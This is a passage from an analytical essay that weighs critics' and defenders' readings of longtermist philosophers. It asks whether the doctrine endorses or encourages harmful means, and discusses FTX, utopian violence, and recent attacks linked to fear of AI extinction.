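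Another change matters more for the charges about harm. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill moved from what is best to what we ought to do by assuming that constraints and prerogatives "tend to be outweighed" when the stakes are very high. (A prerogative is a permission to put your own life and projects ahead of the greater good.) In 2021, they replaced this assumption with a more cautious principle that applies only where no serious side constraint is involved.

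### What Ord and MacAskill say against harmful means

Since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, defenders have most often replied to disputed quotations by citing contrary statements elsewhere. FTX's founder, Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. On 12 November, MacAskill (2022) wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that the exchange's leaders had more likely than not used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. He added that "A clear-thinking EA should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and cited earlier writings, including passages from Ord's *The Precipice* and his own *What We Owe the Future* (2022), to show that the movement had long taught this.

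Ord's book lists things that people worried about existential risk should not do. He tells them not to be fanatical or take irreversible steps on their own. He also tells them never to act without integrity, however urgent the cause, because one person who does so could discredit the cause and damage everything it hopes to achieve.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues against doing harm for the long-term good. He says that calculations that seem to justify a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome.

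In a footnote to the 2021 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term consequences. They think it would not, for two reasons. First, they say that something close to an absolute prohibition becomes much more plausible when a side constraint is this serious. Second, they say there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. For example, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

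These statements are good evidence against the charge that Ord and MacAskill endorse harmful means. They all predate FTX's collapse, so nobody can dismiss them as after-the-fact excuses. Balwit had also pointed out that major longtermist organizations publish pieces on their websites against causing harm for good ends. Torres's rejoinder breaks off before reaching that part of Balwit's essay.

The same statements are much weaker evidence about whether longtermism influenced Bankman-Fried's conduct, and quotations from Ord can't settle that question. *What We Owe the Future* came out about three months before FTX collapsed, too late to affect his earlier decisions. Ord's warning was older, but it could only prevent harm if longtermists followed it. MacAskill wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he "did not listen" and must have thought he was above such considerations.

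Some people thought MacAskill's answer didn't fit the movement's own ideas. Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* points out that, by his own definition, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) offers two ways to reconcile his answer with that aim. First, utilitarians since Bentham have tried to narrow the gap between their theory and ordinary morality. Second, effective altruists needn't be utilitarians, so they can consistently limit how people may benefit others.

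### Prohibitions that depend on results

The two ways of reconciling the positions lead to different kinds of prohibition. One rests on principle and holds even when breaking it would do more good, while the other rests on the bad results of breaking it. Ord's reason for acting with integrity concerns results, though he words the rule without exceptions. MacAskill gives reasons of both kinds, as he and Greaves do in their footnote. MacAskill doesn't seem to regard every prohibition as absolute, since his 2017 article with Benjamin Todd on harmful jobs left room for extraordinary exceptions.

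*Astronomical Cake*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives a careful defence of the second kind. It argues that high stakes make choosing the better option more important, but don't make a disreputable act more likely to be that option. If stealing to give to ordinary charities does more harm than good, we should assume by default that stealing to give to longtermist ones does too. The post grants that there are "conceivable scenarios where that isn't so", but anyone who thinks they are in one needs a positive argument.

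Whether that default is right depends on why the theft does more harm than good. Suppose a theft hurts its victims as badly as 100 deaths would, and the money cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the money saves eight expected lives, so the theft does more harm than good. If 10¹⁶ future lives count, it saves ten million expected lives, and the same theft seems to do more good than harm.

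Now suppose that people find out about the theft, and the scandal adds two in a billion to the risk of extinction. The theft then makes extinction more likely, and counting future lives makes it even worse. So the default holds for thefts that damage the cause itself, which is Ord's worry, but not for thefts that harm only the victims.

This helps explain why critics think an act's results are a weak basis for prohibiting it. Torres thinks a theory has already gone wrong if only contingent facts stop it from recommending something terrible. As with the nuclear strike on Germany, the calculation gives almost no weight to the victims and rests nearly entirely on a side effect, here the damage to the movement's reputation. That damage happens only if people find out, so someone confident of keeping the secret might think the rule doesn't apply to them.

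Defenders can answer the last point better than the others. Suppose 100 people are each convinced they have found a harmful act that would do more good than harm. Ten are right, and each would do ten units of good. The other 90 are wrong, and each would do five units of harm. If all of them act, they do 100 units of good and 450 of harm. Because all 100 feel sure, feeling sure doesn't show that someone is one of the ten, so they should all follow a rule against acting.

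But the argument from results only works while people can't tell which of the ten cases is theirs. If someone could tell, that argument would permit the harm, and only a prohibition on principle would still forbid it. MacAskill's second reason is therefore the important one for the charge of implication. It answers the charge for longtermists who accept that reason, but a strict consequentialist can't accept it.

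### Judging a quotation

A reader who meets one of these quotations can ask:

1. What did the author write in full, and what did the critic leave out?
2. Is the author speaking for themselves or working out what a theory implies?
3. Which of the three charges does the critic want the quotation to support?
4. Do the missing words make a difference to that charge?
5. Has the author changed the passage since?

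Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 premise that constraints "tend to be outweighed", as fully stated, applies only when the stakes are very high, and "tend to" allows exceptions. They present the premise as their own view and defend it over several pages.

The premise doesn't support the charge that Greaves and MacAskill endorse harmful means, because they are mainly concerned with what people must give up. Their examples are switching careers, living more frugally and choosing where to donate, and they say in a note that prerogatives are more relevant here than constraints. But the premise does support the charge that their view implies harmful means can be justified. It explicitly covers constraints, longtermists think the stakes are very often high, and Greaves and MacAskill say in the same section that absolutist views tend not to be very plausible. The text around the premise doesn't exempt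 the constraint against killing, but the revision exempts it or at least leaves the matter open. A critic who uses the premise today should therefore say that it comes from 2019.

The same questions apply to what defenders say about critics. Balwit says Torres treats longtermists who won't call climate change an existential risk as "not caring about it at all". Torres asks to see the passage and denies making so strong a claim. Torres had written that, on the longtermist view, we "ought not to worry much" about disasters that pose no existential risk. Balwit quotes those words correctly elsewhere in the same essay, so the milder wording was available to Balwit. Torres is right to deny the stronger claim, though saying that longtermism gives us little reason to worry about such disasters is still a serious accusation.

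Balwit also says Torres argues that all longtermists are utilitarians. A commenter on Balwit's essay objected that Torres had called effective altruism "deeply utilitarian, at least in practice", which allows that some effective altruists aren't utilitarians.

Torres also made a mistake in the rejoinder, saying that Forum posts that pleased the movement's leaders could win prizes of up to $500. They later added a note beside the claim, apologizing and explaining that the prizes had ended. Readers can therefore see both the original claim and why it was wrong, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's readers can't learn as much about the missing sentence.

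## Reading a philosophical argument as the ideology of a movement

The full text of a disputed passage can show what its author meant, but it is much less useful for judging the charge that people who accept the doctrine become more likely to do or excuse harm.

### Two questions about one text

Suppose a guidebook says that a mountain path is safe for experienced walkers in dry weather. A geologist can check this by looking at the path. To find out whether the book causes accidents, somebody would have to ask the rescue team who they rescue, whether those people had read the book, and whether walkers who hadn't read it have fewer accidents. Even if the claim is true, readers who forget the part about the weather could die on the path.

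We can read a text as philosophy and ask whether its argument is sound, or read it as ideology and ask what it leads its believers to do or excuse. The first question depends on the text itself and any evidence for or against its premises. To answer the second, we need to know what people read, what they took from it, what they did, and what similar people did without it.

The two readings may concern different versions of a view. A philosopher should test the best version, whereas someone studying a movement needs the version its members hold, which may be older or cruder. Belfield argued in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that newer formulations escape many criticisms of Bostrom. That is a good philosophical answer, but it helps with the charge of influence only if the people with money and power learned their longtermism from the newer books.

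Crary uses "ideology" in a more political sense. She thinks longtermism owes its success to its compatibility with the economic arrangements that made its donors rich, rather than to the quality of its moral thinking. In her view, it lets these donors see themselves as saviours of the world when they are complicit in its injustices. She admires the philosopher Kieran Setiya's review of MacAskill's book but faults him for treating longtermism as a "mere set of ideas". She is mainly concerned with legal, gradual harm, so she calls the suspicions of fraud against donors such as Bankman-Fried a "sideshow".

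Crary's reading is hard to test. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary calls this empty rhetoric because he goes on to recommend donating to effective non-profits. She may be right about him. But if she counts his silence about the economy as confirmation of her reading and dismisses a sentence against Shell, it is hard to say what he could have written that would count against it.

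### Advice, money and admirers

Balwit complains in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres takes sentences from academic papers and judges them as if they were direct advice. If we treated other philosophy like this, she says, we would worry that philosophy professors might act out the trolley problems they discuss.

Torres replies that the study of existential risk has an "integral activist component", as climate science does, and that its researchers aim to change the world as well as describe it. Torres has the stronger argument here, because Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill all write about where donors should give, which makes their work more practical than a trolley problem. But advising people to fund pandemic research is very different from advising them to hurt anyone.

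Torres also cites effective altruism's funding, saying that $46.1 billion had been committed to the movement. That total included funds for global poverty and animal welfare, and much of it was the paper wealth of FTX's founders, which vanished in November 2022. Balwit estimated that about $20 billion of the total came from philanthropists engaged with longtermist ideas, and that roughly $200 million a year was actually spent on longtermist causes.

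Even the smaller figure matters, since $200 million a year would save about 50,000 lives if donors spent it on bednets. Nobody knows how much of the money would otherwise have gone to bednets, and some of it paid for work that may prevent deaths. But people give differently because of these arguments, which is the best-documented influence longtermism has had. Crary adds that such foundations shape public life without answering to voters, while tax exemptions leave voters with less to spend.

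In 2021, Torres called longtermism an "increasingly influential moral worldview" in Current Affairs. The following year, Elon Musk recommended MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy". This shows that Musk agreed with the book, but not that it influenced him. He founded SpaceX in 2002 with the aim of reaching Mars, 15 years before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism", so he may have recognized his own ambitions in the book.

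The science writer Adam Becker examines this kind of use in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about technology billionaires and the futures they promise. He argues that visions of superhuman AI and space settlement let them present the growth of their companies as a moral duty and justify nearly anything they want to do. On this account, the ideas are partly an excuse for what the billionaires wanted anyway. Even as an excuse, they can do damage by winning over employees and quieting critics who would otherwise object.

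### The argument from utopian violence

Critics who fear harms worse than misdirected money usually appeal to history. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a well-known version of the argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that if a perfect society would make everyone happy forever, its value is infinite, so a few million deaths can seem justified to achieve it. Anyone who hears of the plan and opposes it then seems infinitely evil, because they are blocking an infinite good.

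Torres made a similar argument to Farsight, citing as precedents Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich and the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. The rebellion's leader believed he was the younger brother of Jesus and tried to establish a heavenly kingdom.

In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) responded to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had suggested that people alive today might determine whether life fills the galaxy. Singer warned that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history had given Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. He didn't suggest that anyone now writing about the "hinge of history" would condone atrocities, but he said Marx never contemplated that a regime governing in his name would terrorize its people either. Singer's objection is only about the influence an idea can have, so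 a writer's good character doesn't answer it.

Marx is the most useful of these examples, because his followers did things in his name that he hadn't planned. The Nazi case fits badly. The Nazis murdered Jews because of a racial doctrine, and it is hard to believe they would have spared them if they had expected the Reich to last only 50 years.

The list also leaves out utopians who harmed almost no one. Robert Owen's followers set up an ideal community at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825, and it collapsed within a few years. The Shakers declined in number, largely because they were celibate. Lenin and Hitler, by contrast, controlled states, which suggests that utopian hopes are most dangerous when the people who hold them have armies and police and nobody can stop them.

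Balwit grants that utopian ideologies have led to some of the gravest atrocities in recent history. She calls it an open question whether longtermism is more susceptible to this than other ideologies, but says that most longtermists aren't utopians. They have no detailed picture of the ideal future and want to leave the choice to the people who will live in it. That is an important difference from Stalin, who enforced a plan. But the first half of Pinker's argument applies even without a plan, because 10¹⁶ future lives would make a few million deaths look small.

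Torres thinks the calculations should use infinity, because some physicists have speculated that a civilization could escape into neighbouring universes. Using infinity would undermine the case for reducing existential risk. If the future is infinitely valuable, a 90% chance and a 91% chance of reaching it both have infinite expected value, so raising the chance from 90% to 91% adds nothing.

The second half of Pinker's argument applies only if a movement has people it can see as enemies. No one opposes stopping an asteroid, and few people object to better vaccines. But identifiable people are building advanced AI, and some of those who fear it believe these people are about to kill everyone. If Pinker is right about how utopian violence starts, it would be most likely to appear in the part of the field concerned with AI.

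### Whether the warning proves too much

One reader of Singer's essay replied that somebody could have given the same warning to the young Singer, who became famous for writing about the suffering of farm animals. If billions of animals are suffering, a fanatic might conclude that violence is justified. The reader thought that any moral view that ranks problems by importance could be used this way.

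Something like this did happen, on a small scale. Since the 1970s, activists calling themselves the Animal Liberation Front have burned laboratories and meat plants. People generally conclude that arson is wrong, and few conclude that animal suffering doesn't matter. Singer himself has argued against violence on behalf of animals.

Another reader pointed out that moral views with firm constraints can rank problems by importance and still rule out atrocities on principle. That weakens the objection, because views that include the any-means premise, or leave readers free to supply it, are more open to abuse than views that rule it out.

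The first reader also claimed never to have seen a prominent researcher publicly recommend violence of any kind. This claim is too strong if violence includes force by states, since Bostrom had defended preemptive attack in 2002.

A third commenter distinguished whether a view is true from whether it is dangerous to spread, two questions that Singer's essay conflates. If a true view is dangerous to spread, the commenter argued, the remedy is to present it more carefully. The commenter also wanted critics to weigh the consequences of their own words, since comparing longtermism to the Third Reich could make people less willing to prevent pandemics.

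The same commenter noted that a critic's verdict largely depends on whether they compare longtermism to utopian ideologies that people can easily abuse or to movements that extended moral concern to people whom others had ignored. It would be better to ask whether a particular version of longtermism limits the means people may use, and how much power its believers have.

Crary thinks longtermism has too few limits. She writes that it would seem to make preventing extinction important enough to justify "almost any means", including steps that led to the deaths of millions, and she credits Torres with stressing this. She allows that not all longtermists contemplate extreme measures, but says that even those who oppose them offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like a murderous dictator. Her essay cites Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper but doesn't mention its exemption for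 serious side constraints. A reader might still think that one exemption in an academic paper is a weak safeguard for a movement.

Singer's remedy is to reduce extinction risk in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He says that if we live at the hinge of history, helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely to improve things as almost anything else, and that it will have done good even if we don't. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022) uses the same idea to answer the worry about fanaticism.

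Somebody who follows this advice won't bomb anyone for the sake of the future, but the factual claim behind it may be wrong. One reader of Singer's essay thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. If that reader is right, donors still have to choose between helping people now and making the future safer.

### The defence from debate and from conduct

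Balwit points out that an autocrat could claim to be serving the long-term future while merely ignoring the needs of people alive today, but that many ideologies can be misused in the same way. This answers the claim that longtermism is uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show that all ideals are equally useful as excuses. A ruler can more easily dismiss complaints by appealing to people who don't exist yet, because those people can't contradict him.

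She also says longtermists raise these dangers themselves. They have written papers on fanaticism, and she takes Häggström's unease about what a politician might do with Bostrom's arithmetic as a sign of health. Thorstad's series on what effective altruists do admirably includes a part on criticism. Beckstead has added a note to the passage in his thesis about rich and poor countries. Crary reports that the note denies that lives in rich countries have more intrinsic value and says public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary objects that he hasn't disavowed the passage's reasoning.

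Other critics describe a less open movement. Torres says that three collaborators withdrew because they feared for their careers, not because they disagreed. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who criticized the field's methods in a 2021 paper, wrote that colleagues had warned them they might lose funding over it. Lively debate among researchers also may not restrain a politician who has heard the large numbers but not the objections.

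Balwit's last point is that longtermists try to prevent nuclear war and biological attacks, and that many of those who work on pandemics also worked on COVID-19. An honest account of longtermism's influence has to include this work. If belief in longtermism leads a hundred people to work on vaccines and one to commit a crime, both the vaccine work and the crime are effects of the belief.

### People who have done serious harm

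As far as public reporting shows, nobody has committed mass violence and justified it by the value of future lives. The closest cases are quite different from one another.

The case of Sam Bankman-Fried gives the most support to the charge, though his crime was fraud. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, his former colleague and girlfriend, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" worked within utilitarianism. His view, as she recalled it, is close to the any-means premise.

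Ellison also said that Bankman-Fried would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good. If heads made the world 2.1 times as good, each toss would raise its expected value by 5%. After ten tosses, the expected value would be about 1.6 times the original, but the chance that the world still existed would be one in 1,024. The judge referred to this willingness to gamble when sentencing Bankman-Fried.

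Under Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb, Bankman-Fried should refuse the coin toss, since it has a 50% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The reasoning Ellison described therefore comes from maximizing expected value without limits, not from maxipok. Greaves and MacAskill do rely on expected value, but they leave room for the side constraints that Bankman-Fried apparently rejected.

Bankman-Fried's motives are hard to separate. Crary notes that in 2012 MacAskill advised him, then an undergraduate, to earn money in order to give it away. So the movement probably influenced his choice of career. But customers' money also went into political donations, property and risky investments, and many people commit fraud without any moral theory. Shortly after FTX collapsed, he told a reporter in private messages that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had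 meant something narrower. The testimony makes it plausible that utilitarian reasoning helped him excuse the fraud, but it doesn't show that he would have been honest without that reasoning.

The attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is closer to what critics fear. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that police found the 20-year-old suspect carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction". Authorities say he wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". Prosecutors say he was also carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* describes online posts in which he called AI systems "unaligned" with their creators' interests. He used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking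 machines in the *Dune* novels.

If he wrote these things, fear of extinction was probably part of his motive. The word "unaligned" also suggests that he had picked up some AI safety vocabulary. But none of the reported extracts mentions Bostrom's calculations or the value of future generations, and someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone now alive could be desperate without accepting longtermism.

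The court hasn't heard all the evidence either. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that the defendant's lawyer said his client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The defendant had pleaded not guilty, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Psychosis and ideas can both contribute to an attack, since the content of a delusion often comes from what the person has been reading. But if he was psychotic, his case is a poor guide to how the ideas affect most people who hold them.

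Prosecutors have also charged people linked to a small group known as the Zizians with killings in California and Vermont, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in January 2025. Another of the dead was a landlord who was due to testify against members of the group. Several of the Zizians came from the Bay Area community around Yudkowsky's institute and shared its fear of AI, but they later turned against that community, and some protested at one of its retreats in 2019. The group also held extreme views about veganism and decision theory. Its history shows an association with the movement, and perhaps that the movement attracts some unstable people, but not that anyone killed for the sake of the far future.

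### How much a lack of cases would prove

Animal Liberation Front activists often claim their attacks publicly and say they acted for animals, which is clear evidence that the movement's ideas influenced them. Nobody has claimed a killing in this way on behalf of 10¹⁶ future people, and that counts against any suggestion that longtermism regularly makes its believers violent.

An absence of political violence among longtermists would be limited evidence that their view doesn't encourage it, because there are few longtermists and political violence is rare. Suppose 10,000 people hold the view strongly, and one person in a million in the general population commits serious political violence each year. Over five years, we would expect 0.05 cases among the believers if the view had no effect. If it made them ten times as likely to be violent, we would expect 0.5 cases, with about a 61% chance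 of seeing none. With these figures, an absence of cases would be strong evidence only against an increase of about 60 times or more.

The number of attacks is also weak evidence about the danger that worries Häggström, which is one decision by someone who commands nuclear weapons. It may also be too early to count, since Marx and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848 and the Bolsheviks didn't take power until 1917, while Bostrom's first paper on existential risk is less than 25 years old.

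But this lack of evidence doesn't support the critics' view. To show that longtermism makes violence more likely, critics could compare longtermists with similar people who reject it, for example by asking both groups whether they would excuse a serious harm that reduced the risk of extinction. They would also have to check whether people came to excuse such harms after becoming longtermists, or became longtermists because they already excused them.

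### Popper's Plato and Singer's critics in Germany

Philosophers have argued before about whether a text can be to blame for a movement's actions. Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), written during the Second World War, presented Plato as an ancestor of totalitarianism. Popper opened the first volume with a passage from Plato's *Laws* which says that nobody should ever be without a leader. Ronald Levinson, who defended Plato in a 1953 book, objected that the passage is about military discipline. Popper answered that Plato wanted people to live like this in peace as well as in war. A reader needs the whole passage to see that each man had a point, because it mentions both peace and war.

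Popper's second volume attacked Hegel. In 1951 the philosopher Walter Kaufmann accused Popper of using "quilt quotations", which stitch together sentences from different places as if they formed one argument. He also questioned the influence that Popper claimed for Hegel, because Nazi writers seldom cited Hegel and usually disapproved of him when they did. Both complaints apply to the present dispute. Torres's critics have concentrated on the first, but the second matters for the charge of influence, since it is worth checking whether the people who committed a crime had read a thinker and agreed with him before blaming him for it.

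Singer has himself been the target of such an argument. In *Practical Ethics* he defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborn babies, with their parents' agreement. When he was due to lecture in Germany in 1989, protesters compared his views to the Nazi programme in which doctors murdered around 200,000 or more disabled people, and organizers withdrew invitations. In Zurich two years later, a man tore off Singer's glasses and smashed them. Singer, three of whose grandparents died in the Holocaust, replied that the Nazis hadn't killed for the sake of the children or their families.

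The charge of endorsement against Singer was partly true, since he did approve of some killings, though not of the Nazis' killings or their reasons. Disabled people also had good grounds to ask whether his arguments would make others value their lives less. Answering that question required evidence about doctors, parents and public attitudes, which shouting him down couldn't provide. Testing the charge against longtermism likewise requires evidence about longtermists.

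Thirty years later, Singer himself invoked the thousand-year Reich to criticize a view that he thought others might misuse. He was milder than his own critics had been. He said the living authors did not approve of atrocities, and he asked them to choose safer means without asking them to stop speaking.

### Explaining an argument by its author's motives

Both sides in the dispute over longtermism also try to explain why their opponents say what they say. Torres stresses that Balwit worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was therefore defending her boss. Torres says that agreeing with the criticism would have ended Balwit's chances of future jobs or funding. Torres also suggests that longtermism attracts wealthy white people because it gives them another reason not to care about suffering in the Global South.

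Balwit writes that Torres seems to set out to prove longtermism dangerous and is willing to shape quotations to that end. Others have attributed Torres's criticism to a personal grievance against former colleagues. Torres wrote that the "religious ideologues" who voted against the rejoinder surely hadn't read it. One reader, who also rejected total utilitarianism, found this assumption of bad faith "extraordinarily off-putting" and thought it would push undecided people towards the view Torres was attacking.

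Some of these explanations may be correct, but they can't settle who is right. Bostrom's paper contains the words "for standard utilitarians" even if Balwit defended him only to keep her job, and he did call preemptive attack a responsibility even if Torres wrote out of resentment. Anyone can check both facts without knowing Balwit's or Torres's motives. Money can help explain why longtermism spread, but it can't show whether future people matter.

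A writer's motives matter when readers have to take the writer's word for something, as they do with Balwit's statement that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist. Torres says that many people inside effective altruism, including some at its leading institutes, privately find longtermism atrocious but keep quiet to protect their funding. Readers can't check that claim either, and Torres has an obvious interest in it being true.
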